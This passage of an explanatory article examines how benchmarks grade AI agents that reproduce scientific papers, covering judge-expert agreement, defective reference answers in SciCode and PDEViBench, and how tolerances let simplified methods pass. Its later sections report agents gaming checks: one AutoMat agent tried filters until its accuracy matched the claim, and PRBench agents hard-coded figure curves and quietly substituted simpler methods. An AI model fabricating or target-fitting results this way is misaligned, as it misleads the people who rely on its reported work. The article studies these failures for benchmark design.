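The most successful agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 53% of the claims, and the least successful, Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded on 23%. When agents had to work out the procedure mainly from the paper's text, all except Claude Code with Opus had success rates near zero. When agents had the authors' code, models or data, success rates ranged from 37% to 71%.

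### How well AutoMat's judge agrees with experts

Huang and colleagues had experts score 40 of the runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. For each run, the expert was an author of the paper that the claim came from. They measured agreement with the quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size and allows for agreement by chance:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

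Over the 40 runs, the squared difference between the two scores averaged 0.825. Randomly shuffling the judge's scores among the runs would raise that average to about 2.65. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.825/2.65, or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The judge's score was within one point of the expert's in 80% of the 40 runs. The two scores were identical in 31 runs, differed by one point in one run, and differed by two points in the other eight. In five of those eight, the expert gave a 3 for partial success and the judge gave a 1 for failure. Huang and colleagues explain that materials scientists know how hard these calculations are and reward sensible progress, while the judge applies the scale more strictly.

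These disagreements had little effect on which runs counted as successful. The judge and the experts agreed on success or failure in 38 of 40 runs. The experts counted as successes all 13 runs that the judge gave a 4 or a 5, plus two that it scored lower, so the published success rates may be slightly too low. But the sample is small, and even if a fifth of the judge's successes were really failures, there would be about a 5% chance of finding no failures among 13.

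Agreement also varied with the type of task. Kappa was 0.83 when the agent only had to interpret finished output, but 0.59 when it had to reproduce a claim mainly from the paper. Only one expert scored each run, so we don't know how closely two experts would have agreed on these harder cases, or how much of the disagreement came from errors by the judge.

The judge was less reliable at explaining why runs failed. It could give a run several labels, such as "procedural incompleteness" or "methodological deviation". On 73 runs, its labels matched the experts' exactly only 48% of the time, with an average F1 score of 0.61. A run that stops because a file is missing could reasonably get either of these labels, or a third for failed execution. Huang and colleagues use the labels only to describe overall trends. A count of "methodological deviation" labels, used to estimate how often agents changed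 the method, is much less certain than the success rate.

### Using human replications as the reference

Sometimes the published result is not the right answer. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to replicate claims from social and behavioural science by repeating a study's method on new data. It uses 39 studies that human teams had already tried to replicate for SCORE, a research programme on the credibility of published claims. The teams replicated the claim in 20 studies and failed to in 19, so an agent that assumes the paper is right will be wrong about half the time.

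Each human team wrote a preregistration, a plan that it filed before analysing the new data and that stated what would count as a successful replication. It also wrote a final report. These documents supply most of the expected answers for the benchmark's 3,128 checkpoints:

| What the agent has to do | Checkpoints | Source of the expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extract facts from the paper | 936 | Three human annotators |
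| Find new data online | 86 | Web links in the preregistration |
| Plan the replication | 1,170 | The preregistration |
| Prepare and run the analysis | 390 | None: the judge inspects the logs |
| Interpret the output | 507 | The human team's report |
| Decide whether the claim replicated | 39 | The human team's conclusion |

GPT-4o judges most of the checkpoints. Because it compares the agent's plan with one team's plan, it may mark down an agent that chooses a different but equally sound analysis. The annotators' scores give some idea of how much correct answers can differ. When Nguyen and colleagues compared each annotator's notes with those of the other two, the average score was 71 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 64 on the same task, so it is closer to human performance than its score alone suggests.

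For the 390 checkpoints without a reference, the judge checks whether the agent installed the software, ran the code, dealt with errors and recorded the output. An agent can do all this and still compute the wrong thing. GPT-5 and o3 each scored about 95 for running the analysis, but GPT-5 reached the human team's conclusion in only 30 of the 39 studies and o3 in 26.

An agent can also score high on interpretation and reach the wrong conclusion. GPT-5-mini scored 87 out of 100 for interpreting its output, yet its conclusion was right in only 19 studies, one fewer than if it had always answered that the claim replicated. The interpretation score is an average of 13 items per study, so an agent that describes the statistics well loses few points for a wrong conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues regard the judge's scores as approximate and also report how often the conclusions were right.

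### The case for numbers and the case for criteria

Ye and colleagues deliberately avoided rubrics in *ReplicationBench*, their benchmark of astrophysics papers. Agents fill in numbers and a program compares them with the published values, so no expert or language model has to make a subjective judgement. Ye and colleagues also argue that this makes tasks cheaper to create and grade. PaperBench supports this argument, since each of its rubrics took several weeks from first reading to final approval, and one round of grading for all 20 papers costs about $1,320. Comparing numbers costs almost nothing, and nobody has to measure a judge's errors.

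They also gave partial credit without a rubric by splitting each paper into tasks of different difficulty, so an agent that gets only halfway can still pass the easier tasks.

Rubric designers argue that a number can be right even when the method is wrong. Qiu and colleagues describe an agent that simplified the equations for a nucleus and still got its binding energy and radius about right. In AutoMat, the run that used the wrong part of the data came within 0.001 of the published accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues object that most benchmarks assess only the outcome, not the process. Starace and colleagues are less critical of comparing numbers. They accept that matching all of a paper's results would replicate it, and they use criteria mainly to reward partial progress.

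In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests. Ye and colleagues object to basing the score on judgement, but they use judgement to find out what the score misses. They asked experts to read some of the runs and rate how well the agent had understood the task, how well it had carried it out and whether it had cheated. The experts found that some agents had deliberately implemented a simplified version of the method, which someone outside the field might not have noticed. A language model then labelled more runs, and Ye and colleagues recommend using an automated judge to penalise guessed answers.

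A numerical check is better than a rubric when the agent can't see the answer, correct programs agree closely and the likely shortcuts give clearly different results. With AutoMat's claims, the agent can see the answer, and in experiments that train new models, correct programs often don't agree closely. For such tasks, a judge that occasionally makes mistakes is probably better than a numerical check that any agent can pass by copying the answer, or that correct work often fails.

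### The reference answers inside a rubric

A rubric still needs reference answers, because each criterion needs something to compare the work with. In PRBench, 60% of the score depends on stored numbers. One of PaperBench's result leaves requires the average score to drop for every model and dataset tested when a certain term is removed. This reference answer is a direction instead of a number, but it still comes from the paper and could be wrong.

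Criteria for code work in the same way. Another PaperBench leaf requires code that runs a particular model on a particular test set and grades the predictions by exact match. The rubric's writers took these details from the paper, so the judge compares the agent's program with a written description of a reference solution. AutoMat's hidden procedures serve the same purpose and are more detailed.

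A wrong reference answer does less damage when it is one of many criteria in a rubric. In SciCode, one wrong stored output can make a whole problem unsolvable, whereas one wrong leaf in a rubric with 100 equally weighted leaves lowers a correct submission's score by one point, to 99%. The error is also harder to notice, because 99% doesn't look suspicious and few agents score anywhere near it.

If a benchmark requires a high score in every dimension, a single error in the reference can again make a correct program fail. Suppose a task in PRBench had ten equally weighted reference curves and one was wrong. A program that computed all ten correctly would get a data score of at most 0.9, and it would fail because passing requires more than 0.9.

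## How often are the reference answers themselves wrong?

SciCode rejected correct programs so often that its scores did not reflect most of what the models could do. In an audit published in August 2026, Hu and colleagues checked all 65 problems in the test set and found 263 defects. They classify 192 of these as making the benchmark reject correct programs. Those defects affect 58 of the 64 problems that remained after they dropped one, about focusing a laser beam, because it had no unique answer.

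Only a minority of these defects are wrong reference answers. Most lie in the prompt or the test.

### How the audit worked

Hu and colleagues took the problems one at a time:

1. An expert in the field ran the reference solution against its own tests and marked every defect.
2. The expert made the smallest fix that would work, and recomputed the stored answers if changing the text was not enough.
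3. Another expert tried to reproduce the defect and to refute the fix. If the defect or the fix did not hold up, they overturned the fix and redid it.
4. Before each release, a program checked that every recorded change appeared in the released files and that every changed field had a record. It also ran the corrected reference solutions against the corrected tests.

Running a reference solution against its own tests cannot reveal an error they share, so the experts also rederived the expected results. Of the 192 defects that cause correct programs to be rejected, 150 require knowledge of the physics or mathematics to recognise.

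All the reviewers were authors of the audit, and the later reviews only checked defects already on the list. We therefore don't know how many of the same defects an outside expert would have listed.

### What was wrong

| Type of defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt leaves a convention open | 77 | Which of two energy bands to use |
| The reference answer or a formula is wrong | 33 | A minus sign that should be a plus |
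| The test depends on one random sequence or one numerical scheme | 22 | Valid time-stepping schemes differ by about 10⁻², far more than the tolerance |
| The test cannot tell right programs from wrong ones | 14 | Returning zero passes |
| The tolerance is too tight | 13 | Rounding over 100,000 steps exceeds a limit of 10⁻⁶ |
| The prompt contradicts the reference answer | 9 | The prompt excludes a boundary that the reference includes |
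| No valid method gives the reference answer | 9 | The reference calculation stopped before it had converged |
| Clerical errors | 85 | A physical constant without its leading digits |

The three types of defect that directly concern the reference answer (wrong, contradictory or impossible to reproduce) account for 51 of the 262 defects in the table, or about a fifth. Fewer than 51 are wrong stored values, because some are mistakes in a formula or label that no test depends on.

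Unstated conventions are the largest group. For example, the Haldane problem doesn't specify which band to use. Its test also compared the stored value with the program's raw sum, which is only close to an integer on a finite grid.

### Two defects worked through

One SciCode problem requires a program that solves Burgers' equation by dividing an interval into cells. The program first computes the average of the initial state over each cell. The initial state is sin x − 1 for x ≤ 0 and sin x + 1 for x > 0, so it jumps from −1 to +1 at zero.

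The three-point Gauss rule estimates a cell's average from its value at three points:

average = (5/18) · u(left) + (8/18) · u(centre) + (5/18) · u(right)

The original tests used 9, 29 and 99 cells. With an odd number of cells, the middle cell has its centre exactly on the jump. The left and right values cancel, which leaves (8/18) · u(0). By the prompt's definition, u(0) is −1 and the average is −4/9. The reference answer assumed that u(0) is +1, so it expected +4/9. (The exact average is zero.)

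A program that followed the prompt therefore failed. Hu and colleagues changed the tests to use 10, 30 and 100 cells, which puts the jump on the edge between two cells, where the rule has no sample point. They did not need to change the tolerance.

In another problem, the prompt gave the wrong formula for the weighted Jacobi method. This method solves a system of linear equations by repeatedly improving a guess, and a weight ω controls how far each step moves. The formula left out the term (1 − ω)x, which keeps part of the old guess.

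The equations 2x − y = 1 and −x + 2y = 1 (chosen for this example) have the solution x = y = 1. With ω = 2/3 and equal starting guesses, the prompt's formula replaces x with (1 + x)/3 at each iteration and converges to 1/2, whereas the correct formula also adds x/3 and converges to 1. Some models' programs passed the original test for this step and failed the corrected one, as you'd expect if they had copied the faulty formula. An expert who used the textbook method instead of the prompt's formula would have failed the original test.

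### Scores before and after

Hu and colleagues ran 12 models on both versions of the benchmark, with the scientific background included in the prompt. These are six of them:

| Model | Steps solved, original | Steps solved, corrected | Problems solved, original | Problems solved, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% | 23.4% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% | 20.3% | 90.6% |
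| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% | 23.4% | 81.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9% | 89.9% | 26.6% | 79.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% | 21.9% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3% | 83.7% | 9.4% | 68.8% |

Every model gained between 29 and 40 percentage points on steps and between 53 and 70 on whole problems. The gain on problems is larger because one rejected step is enough to fail a problem.

The corrections also changed the ranking. Kimi K3 solved the most steps on the original benchmark but came tenth on the corrected one, and Seed 2.1 Pro fell from first to sixth on whole problems. Most of these scores come from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. A defect in the benchmark that makes every model's program fail lowers every score, which would explain why the strongest models had seemed to stop improving.

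To separate the effect of better tests from that of better prompts, Hu and colleagues took the programs that the models had written for the original prompts and ran them, unchanged, against the corrected tests. GPT-5.5 went from 160 to 200 solved steps out of 287, and it reached 273 when it wrote new programs for the corrected prompts. Corrected tests and reference answers therefore account for about 35% of its total gain, and for 20% to 27% of the gain of three other models. These shares are slightly too low because 16 steps now require a different function signature, which the old programs could not match. The rest of the gain comes from clearer prompts and some chance variation between the two sets of programs.

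Since most of the gain depends on the prompts, it matters whether the new ones made the problems easier. Hu and colleagues argue that the scientific difficulty is the same. This is convincing when the correction adds a sign convention or a missing digit, but less so for a fibre laser problem whose original prompt left out the grid, the solver's starting guess and the formulas for two saturation powers. With those formulas supplied, the model no longer has to work out some of the physics itself.

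Some steps with listed defects can still be solved. The 192 defects affect 155 steps, and the other 132 have none. Kimi K3 solved about 173 steps on the original benchmark, so it solved at least about 41 of the affected ones. For example, when a step gives the electron charge as "× 10⁻¹⁹ C", a model can usually supply the missing 1.6 from memory.

Errors in SciCode also affect research that uses its tests to judge code. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) used those tests to label programs as correct or defective, then measured how well a language model could tell them apart. Dong acknowledges that some of the "defective" programs may be correct code that the benchmark rejects. If so, the study would have marked the model wrong for correctly approving them.

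Dong's experiments also suggest that a language model can help find mistakes in a benchmark, although it raises false alarms. In one experiment, Dong built 74 small reports of results that were meant to be free of errors. The model flagged 12 of them. It was right about eight, including one with a unit label that contradicted the program's documentation, and wrong about four.

### Reference answers that go out of date

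A reference answer can be correct when the benchmark is released but impossible to reproduce two years later. After the audit, 69 groups of reference answers differed from those in the original release. Recorded corrections explain 64 of the differences. The other five groups changed because the reference code, though byte-for-byte identical, gives different values in a modern software environment.

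Software drift, in which a new version of a program gives a different result from the old one, does not require a bug in either version. For example, an update to a numerical library can flip the sign of an eigenvector without making the result wrong, because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector.

Hu and colleagues do not count the five cases of drift among the 262 defects, but those cases affected scores. On four of the five steps, all four models with matching runs failed against the old values and passed against the new ones. The five steps are less than 2% of the total, but each belongs to a different problem, so drift alone could make about 8% of the problems unsolvable.

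Drift can also stop a program before it computes anything. One SciCode problem automatically imports a plotting library that Hu and colleagues' older test environment lacked, so every program for that problem crashed there. These crashes account for most of the steps that each model passed only in the newer environment.

### A sign error in PDEViBench

In ten of PDEViBench's Helmholtz tasks, the reference answer was right but the prompt was wrong. Linghu and Wang found that the stored solution satisfies the stated equation with the intended source term f, but that the source term shown to the agent had the opposite sign. The equation is linear, so when the boundary values are zero, replacing f with −f turns the solution u into −u. An agent that solves the stated problem perfectly then has a relative error of

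‖−u − u‖ / ‖u‖ = 2

which is 200 times the tolerance of 0.01. In the main experiment, only two of the 50 runs on these tasks passed.

One of these tasks caused both failures in the experiment that gave half the runs the exact solution. The two programs written without the solution solved the equation as stated and failed, with errors of 2.00027 and 2.00009. The two written with it passed, but they solved the equation that the solution satisfies, which was not the one in the prompt. After Linghu and Wang corrected the sign, all four new runs passed.

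Another 20 tasks had reference answers for slightly the wrong shape. The L-shaped domain was supposed to have its inner corner at 0.5, but a 16-point grid has a spacing of 1/15 and no point at 0.5, so the reference put the corner at 8/15. The other shape was a square with a round hole, and the reference gave the hole a staircase edge. All 100 runs on these tasks failed a check of which grid points lie inside the domain.

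The 30 defective tasks make up about a tenth of the main set but account for 148 of the agent's 288 failures. Without them, the agent's pass rate rises from 80.1% to 89.2%.

Linghu and Wang checked every task in the main set for sign errors. They used a computer algebra program to differentiate the stored formula for each manufactured solution and compare the result with the source term in the prompt. Most SciCode problems have no such formula, which is one reason auditing them took so much expert work.

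### When the published number is wrong

A benchmark that takes its reference answers from papers also copies their mistakes. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Huang (2026) had a Claude Opus 4.6 agent reproduce 111 papers that use Quantum ESPRESSO, a program that calculates material properties from quantum mechanics. The agent read each paper, decided which results it could check in two to four hours, and calculated them from scratch.

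The agent compared 571 published numerical claims with its own results. Its results were within 5% of the published value for 75.8% of the claims and within 10% for 83.2%, and the median difference was 0.9%. These rates would probably be lower if the agent had not chosen which claims to attempt.

When the agent missed a paper's claim by more than 5%, the paper wasn't always wrong. The agent's own calculations often had trouble converging, which Huang recorded 60 times, and it sometimes used different approximations. But without being asked for criticism, the agent also raised 88 substantive concerns about 47 of the papers. Huang's largest categories are errors in the paper (21), biased results (20), cases where the agent's calculation seemed better than the paper's (14) and missing corrections (11).

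In three of the papers, the published number itself looks wrong:

- One paper gives 571 meV for the spin–orbit splitting of tungsten disulphide, an energy difference between electron states of opposite spin. The agent got 429 meV, and experiments give 400 to 410. For a related material, molybdenum disulphide, the agent matched the same paper within 2%, which suggests that its method was sound.
- Another gives 142 rydbergs as the energy with which a phosgene molecule sticks to a carbon nanotube. Typical values are between 0.001 and 0.1 rydbergs.
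- A third gives vibration frequencies of 510 to 680 cm⁻¹ for the alloy Fe₂TaAl. The agent got about 180 to 330 cm⁻¹ with two different descriptions of the atoms' inner electrons.

If a benchmark stored the 571 meV with a tolerance of 5%, it would accept answers from about 542 to 600 meV and reject both the agent's better value and the experimental one. The agent traced the discrepancy to the paper's description of tungsten's inner electrons, and an agent that copied this description would probably pass. The number may therefore be a fair reference answer for a task that asks the agent to repeat the paper's calculation, but not for one that asks for the splitting of the real material.

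Benchmark makers would miss most of these problems if they only read the papers. By Huang's count, 85 of the 88 concerns came up only after the agent had run a calculation. That count fell to 63 when a language model reclassified the concerns without seeing Huang's labels, because the agent's notes from its first reading often already contained the substance of the concern. On either count, the physicists who repeated each computation for PRBench had a better chance of catching an error than someone who copied a number from a table.

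The agent's criticism can be wrong too. In a longer study of a single paper about transistors, it reported a vibration frequency of −22 cm⁻¹, which would normally mean that the material is unstable. A reviewer of Huang's manuscript noticed the mistake, which came from drawing a straight line through three points that should lie on a curve.

### What a looser tolerance lets through

When correct programs fail, the easiest repair is to loosen the tolerance, but this also lets more wrong programs pass. For another set of PDEViBench tasks, on L-shaped domains, Linghu and Wang first computed reference answers that were 3.5% to 4.1% too small, because they had applied the boundary values one grid point too far inside. No verdict changed when they corrected the references and scored the runs again, because the tolerance was 10%, which would also have accepted a program that made the same mistake.

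SciCode's original tests let some wrong programs pass. For a problem about how a semiconductor absorbs light, two of the three reference answers were exactly zero and the third was about 10⁻²⁷. All three are far below NumPy's default absolute tolerance, so a program that always returned zero passed. Because of the same default, rerunning the code in Dong's experiments failed to expose four faults in results close to zero.

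Hu and colleagues count only eight defects where the test is too lenient. This is probably an undercount, because they classify a test that "return 0" passes as one that rejects correct programs. Lenient tests are also harder to notice, since people complain when a correct program fails but may take a wrong program that passes for a success.

Some repairs avoid the problem by changing what the test compares. One SciCode step asks for a "whitened" version of several signals, in which they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Infinitely many answers are right, because rotating one gives another, and no sensible tolerance around a single stored array would accept them all. The corrected test instead checks that the output has the required variances and correlations and is a linear combination of the original signals.

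SciCode's corrected helium test still needs its tolerance of 0.05 hartree around the ground-state energy of about −2.904 hartree. The Hartree–Fock method, which treats each electron as moving in the average field of the other, gives about −2.862 hartree. The difference is only 0.042 hartree, so a program that used Hartree–Fock instead of the requested diffusion Monte Carlo could pass.

A tolerance of 0.03 hartree would reject Hartree–Fock. But suppose the energies from correct programs scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.02 hartree (an invented figure). A tolerance of 0.05 would then fail about 1% of them, and a tolerance of 0.03 about 13%. Requiring four times as many samples would take four times as much computation but halve the scatter. The tolerance of 0.03 would then fail only about 0.3% of correct programs and still reject Hartree–Fock.

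## How can a simplified method match the reference?

A program that uses Hartree–Fock could pass SciCode's corrected helium test, because the method's energy is off by only 0.042 hartree and the tolerance is 0.05. Whether a simplified method matches the reference this closely depends on the quantity compared and the test input. A match is also easier to reach if the agent can see the target while it works.

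### When a tolerance can separate two methods

Let d be the largest distance between the reference answer and the output of any correct program. Let D be the distance between the reference answer and the output of the simplified method. To accept every correct program and reject the simplified method, a tolerance τ has to satisfy

d ≤ τ < D

If D is smaller than d, no tolerance works. This condition comes from simple reasoning, not from the literature, and it assumes the simplified method always gives the same answer. In practice its outputs vary too, so D should be the distance to the closest one.

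More computation often reduces d but has little effect on D, which comes from the difference between the two methods. To increase D, a benchmark's makers have to compare a different observable or choose a different test input.

Benchmark makers may consider only d when they set the tolerance. Ye and colleagues describe the tolerances in ReplicationBench as an allowance for sampling differences and numerical effects among equally correct programs. Such a tolerance will accept correct work, but it may still be larger than D.

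Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, write that verification must distinguish acceptable numerical discrepancies from implementation errors. In one of their experiments, language models wrote tests for 17 finite element tasks, and a test counted as successful only if it accepted the reference solution and rejected the faulty programs assigned to it. The model that was best at writing the finite element programs, with 87.1% of its attempts correct, met this standard with only 49.9% of its tests on average. The best test writer reached 82.6%. These results suggest that it is hard to write a test that both accepts correct solutions and rejects faulty ones, though badly chosen tolerances are only one possible reason for a failed test.

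### A pendulum at three amplitudes

Suppose a task asks for the period of a pendulum, which is the time it takes to swing across and back. The exact equation of motion contains the sine of the angle. Textbooks often replace the sine with the angle itself, which is nearly equal to it for small angles, and get T₀ = 2π√(L/g), where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

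According to this formula, the period is the same for small and large swings. The true period grows with the amplitude θ, the largest angle from the vertical:

T = T₀ / agm(1, cos(θ/2))

Here agm is the arithmetic-geometric mean, the value two numbers converge to when you repeatedly replace them with their average and the square root of their product. For an amplitude of 1 radian, the starting numbers are 1 and 0.8776. They become 0.9388 and 0.9368, and after another step both are 0.9378. The small-angle period is therefore 0.9378 times the true one, or 6.2% too short.

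For a pendulum one metre long, the results at three amplitudes are:

| Amplitude | True period | Small-angle period | Error | Result with a 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radians (29°) | 2.038 s | 2.006 s | 1.6% | Pass |
| 1 radian (57°) | 2.139 s | 2.006 s | 6.2% | Fail |
| 2 radians (115°) | 2.666 s | 2.006 s | 25% | Fail |

The small-angle formula passes at every amplitude up to about 0.9 radians. It will therefore pass if the task's author tests only 0.5 radians but fail if the author tests 1 radian, even with the same tolerance.

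A stricter tolerance would also solve the problem here. A program that solves the full equation in small time steps can easily get the period right to within 0.01%, so a tolerance of 0.1% would accept it and reject the formula at all three amplitudes. But at 0.01 radians, the formula is off by only 0.0006%. If correct programs differ by 0.01%, no tolerance can separate them from the formula at that amplitude. This doesn't matter to an engineer who only needs the period of such a small swing, but it does matter to a benchmark maker who wants to know whether an agent can solve the full equation.

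Changing the observable can also help. Suppose the pendulum starts at rest at 0.5 radians and the task asks for its angle after ten full periods. The real pendulum is back at 0.5 radians. The small-angle pendulum runs 1.6% fast, so it is about 16% of a period ahead by then, at 0.27 radians, an error of 46%. A correct program whose period is off by 0.01% would get this angle right to about 0.002%.

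Agents that check their own programs can miss the same kind of error. Hamdi and colleagues analysed 249 runs in which an agent submitted a wrong finite element program. The agent's tests covered too few cases in 73.1% of these runs, and the agent relied on generic consistency checks in 70.3%. Tests with these weaknesses could also miss the error in the small-angle pendulum. An agent that tested only small swings would see almost no error, and checking that energy stays constant might not help, because the simplified equation conserves its own version of the energy.

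### An observable that hardly depends on the method

One PRBench task in nuclear physics requires the Skyrme–Hartree–Fock method, in which each proton and neutron moves in a potential that they all create together. A program starts with a guess at the potential, calculates the particles' states, derives a new potential from their density, and repeats this until the potential stops changing. The agent skipped this loop and solved the Schrödinger equation for a single particle in a fixed potential.

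Qiu and colleagues report that the total binding energies and nuclear radii still came out "reasonably well", but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, which is 12 to 28 times the tolerance of 0.5 MeV. They explain that these energies depend sensitively on the density-dependent fields that the agent had left out.

A binding energy or a radius describes the whole nucleus with one number, and a fixed potential of roughly the right depth and width can get such numbers roughly right. If the task had asked only for these numbers, the agent might have passed, but this is uncertain because "reasonably well" is not a measured error and the tolerance might have been strict. The run therefore came close to a false pass but does not document one.

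Helium has a similar problem if the tolerance is a percentage. Hartree–Fock gets 98.6% of the total energy, so it would pass with a relative tolerance of 2%. It would fail if the task instead asked for the energy needed to remove one electron. Both methods get the remaining ion's energy of −2 hartree exactly right, so the true answer is 0.904 hartree and the Hartree–Fock answer is 0.862. The gap is still 0.042 hartree, but it is now 4.6% of the answer. The random scatter of a correct Monte Carlo program also becomes a larger percentage of the answer, so changing the task helps only if the original 2% tolerance was looser than correct programs needed.

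### Trying alternatives until one matches

An agent that knows the target can try several calculations and keep the one that comes closest. This happened with claim 0007 in AutoMat, Huang and colleagues' benchmark of materials science claims. The claim is that a neural network for predicting an alloy's phases has an accuracy of about 0.89 on test samples with a temperature between 1250 and 1450. The network gives eight numbers for each alloy, and a prediction counts as correct only if all eight are within 0.07 of the true values.

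To check this, the agent had to find the temperature among 35 input features, all of them rescaled. In the hidden reference procedure, temperature is the last feature, and its rescaled value x gives the temperature by

T = x · (1891 − 850) + 850

The range from 1250 to 1450 therefore corresponds to x between about 0.384 and 0.576. The agent picked feature 18 instead. It then tried several ranges, including 0.35 to 0.60, 0.38 to 0.58 and 0.40 to 0.55, and kept the combination whose accuracy was closest to the claim. That accuracy was 0.8894 on 8,411 samples.

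The agent did the rest correctly, loading the right network and using the right definition of accuracy. The judge gave it 5 out of 5 for accuracy, 3 for following the method and 4 overall, which counts as a success. But the run shows only that the network reaches about 0.89 on some set of samples. Huang and colleagues present the run as a case where the number matches but the scientific conclusion remains unverified.

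A stricter tolerance would not have helped, because 0.8894 rounds to 0.89 and the claim gives only two digits. Trying several filters also makes a close match much more likely. Suppose wrong filters give accuracies spread evenly between 0.84 and 0.94 (an invented range). A single wrong filter has a 20% chance of landing within 0.01 of the target. If the agent tries ten unrelated wrong filters, the chance that at least one lands there is 89%.

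The match could also have occurred because the network is about equally accurate at all temperatures. Almost any large set of samples would then give roughly 0.89, so the observable would be a poor test of the filter. Hiding that number from the agent would have stopped it from choosing the filter by its result, but with such uniform accuracy, a wrong filter could still have matched.

### Two models that look the same on a plot

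A program that substitutes a different method can produce a plot that looks the same as the reference even when the numerical results differ. Linghu and Wang describe a case from *ALL–FEM* (Deotale, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026), a system of language model agents that write finite element programs. The best version produced correct code for 28 of 39 benchmark problems. One program used plane strain instead of the required plane stress, and its plotted solution was indistinguishable from the reference. According to Linghu and Wang, the substitution was found only by comparing the program with the reference code.

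Plane stress describes a thin sheet that is free to become thinner when someone pulls on it. Plane strain describes a slice of a long body whose thickness can't change. Take a rectangular plate with a stress σ pulling on two opposite edges. If E is the material's stiffness and ν is its Poisson's ratio, which measures how much it narrows when stretched, the plate stretches by these fractions of its length:

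- plane stress: σ/E
- plane strain: (1 − ν²) · σ/E

For steel, ν is about 0.3, so plane strain makes the stretch 9% too small. This answer would pass with a tolerance of 10% but fail with a tolerance of 5%. For rubber, ν is close to 0.5 and the difference is almost 25%. As with the pendulum, whether the simplified method matches the reference depends on the test input, which here is the material.

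The choice of observable matters even more. The stress along the direction of the pull is σ in both models, so D is exactly zero and comparing this stress cannot distinguish the models at any tolerance. The stress through the thickness is zero in plane stress and νσ in plane strain, so comparing that value would reveal the substitution.

Plots can make the difference harder to see. If the plotting program stretches the colour scale from the smallest to the largest value in each field, two fields that differ by 9% everywhere look identical except for the numbers on the colour bar. People who compare plots by eye are also applying a tolerance, but they haven't chosen it and don't know how large it is.

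### Can a 5% tolerance tell density functionals apart?

A lattice constant is the length of an edge of a crystal's repeating cell. Researchers often calculate it with density functional theory, which needs an approximation, called a functional, for part of the interaction between electrons. One of the simplest functionals, LDA, uses only the electron density at each point. Another, PBE, also uses how quickly the density changes from place to place. Suppose a task requires PBE, the agent uses LDA, and the tolerance on the lattice constant is 5%.

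The published errors of these functionals suggest that the agent would pass. *Comparative study of semilocal density functionals on solids and surfaces* (2016) compares calculated lattice constants with experimental values for 22 solids. The average error is 0.062 Å for LSDA, a version of LDA that treats the two electron spins separately, and 0.053 Å for PBE. Silicon has a lattice constant of 5.43 Å, so a 5% tolerance allows an error of 0.27 Å, more than four times either average.

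*On the accuracy of commonly used density functional approximations* (2015) compares functionals on 18 insulators and semiconductors. It gives errors of 1.4% or less for every functional except RPBE, whose error of 2.6% is still only about half the tolerance. If these figures are averages, individual solids may be further off.

A stricter tolerance could separate LDA from PBE. In these 18 solids, LDA always underestimated the lattice constant and PBE always overestimated it, each by about 1% on average. If the reference answer comes from a PBE calculation, D is therefore about 2% for a typical solid in this group.

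The value of d depends on how much the prompt specifies. AutoMat notes that density functional calculations can be reproduced exactly with the same input file and computing environment, but that papers don't usually include the input files or list every parameter, so two careful programmers may choose different settings. If their results agree to within 0.3% (an invented figure), a tolerance of 1% accepts both and rejects LDA in a typical case.

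This no longer works if the reference answer is the measured lattice constant. Suppose the measured value is 5.00 Å, PBE gives 5.05 Å and LDA gives 4.95 Å. Both are off by 1%, so d and D are equal and any tolerance that accepts one also accepts the other, even though the two calculations differ by 2%.

The requested method can even be less accurate than its substitute. LDA was more accurate than PBE for the 18 insulators and semiconductors, so a tight tolerance around the measured values could reject PBE more often than the simpler LDA. The order depends on the materials, and across the 44 solids in *Density-gradient-free variable in exchange-correlation functionals for detecting inhomogeneities in the electron density* (2018), PBE was slightly more accurate than LDA on average. PBEsol, a functional proposed to give better lattice constants, was clearly more accurate than PBE, with an average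 error of 0.030 Å. An agent that was told to use PBE but used PBEsol would usually come closer to the measurements.

### Invented curves that missed by orders of magnitude

Some substitutes give results so far from the reference answer that they fail even a loose tolerance. Another PRBench task requires the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), a method for calculating the states of a chain of interacting quantum particles. In a warm-up stage, the program builds up the chain and keeps only the most important states. It then sweeps back and forth along the chain to improve the result.

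The agent wrote code for all of these stages, but its sweeps only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that made the figures drew exponential decay curves with hard-coded decay constants instead of using the simulation. Qiu and colleagues found that the data differed from the reference by orders of magnitude in several key figures, and the score for data accuracy was close to zero.

A wrong decay constant can easily cause an error this large. Suppose a quantity falls off as e^(−x/ξ), where x is the distance along the chain, and the true ξ is 10 sites. At x = 50, a program that uses ξ = 5 gives a value about 150 times too small.

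The data check might not catch a more careful fabrication. PRBench gives the agent the paper with its images, so the agent could measure the decay from a printed curve and fit its formula to that. The instructions forbid hardcoded outputs, but Qiu and colleagues observed that agents often drift from such instructions during long runs. Typically, an agent writes plausible simulation code and runs into an error, a convergence problem or a slow calculation. It then produces the output from an analytical approximation, fixed values or a fitted curve instead of finding the cause.

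Agents that struggled with the DMRG task also often fell back on exact diagonalisation, which calculates the states of the whole chain without discarding any. For short chains, it is at least as accurate as DMRG, so a benchmark that only compared numbers for short chains would accept it. On long chains, the program could not finish because it would need too much memory. If each particle has two possible states, a chain of N particles needs vectors with 2ᴺ entries. One vector takes about 8 megabytes for 20 particles and almost 9 terabytes for 40, while PRBench allows between 2 and 8 gigabytes depending on the task.

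### How often simplified methods pass

These cases show that simplified methods can match a reference, but they don't establish a general rate of false passes. In ReplicationBench, agents sometimes simplified the method even when the instructions spelled out the full procedure. Ye and colleagues associate such errors with failed replications but give no count. Qiu and colleagues likewise found that agents that substituted algorithms in PRBench tended to have very low data accuracy. In both benchmarks, then, agents that simplified the method usually seem to have failed.

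AutoMat provides counts, but of something slightly different. Across 425 runs by five agents, the judge applied these labels, sometimes several to one run:

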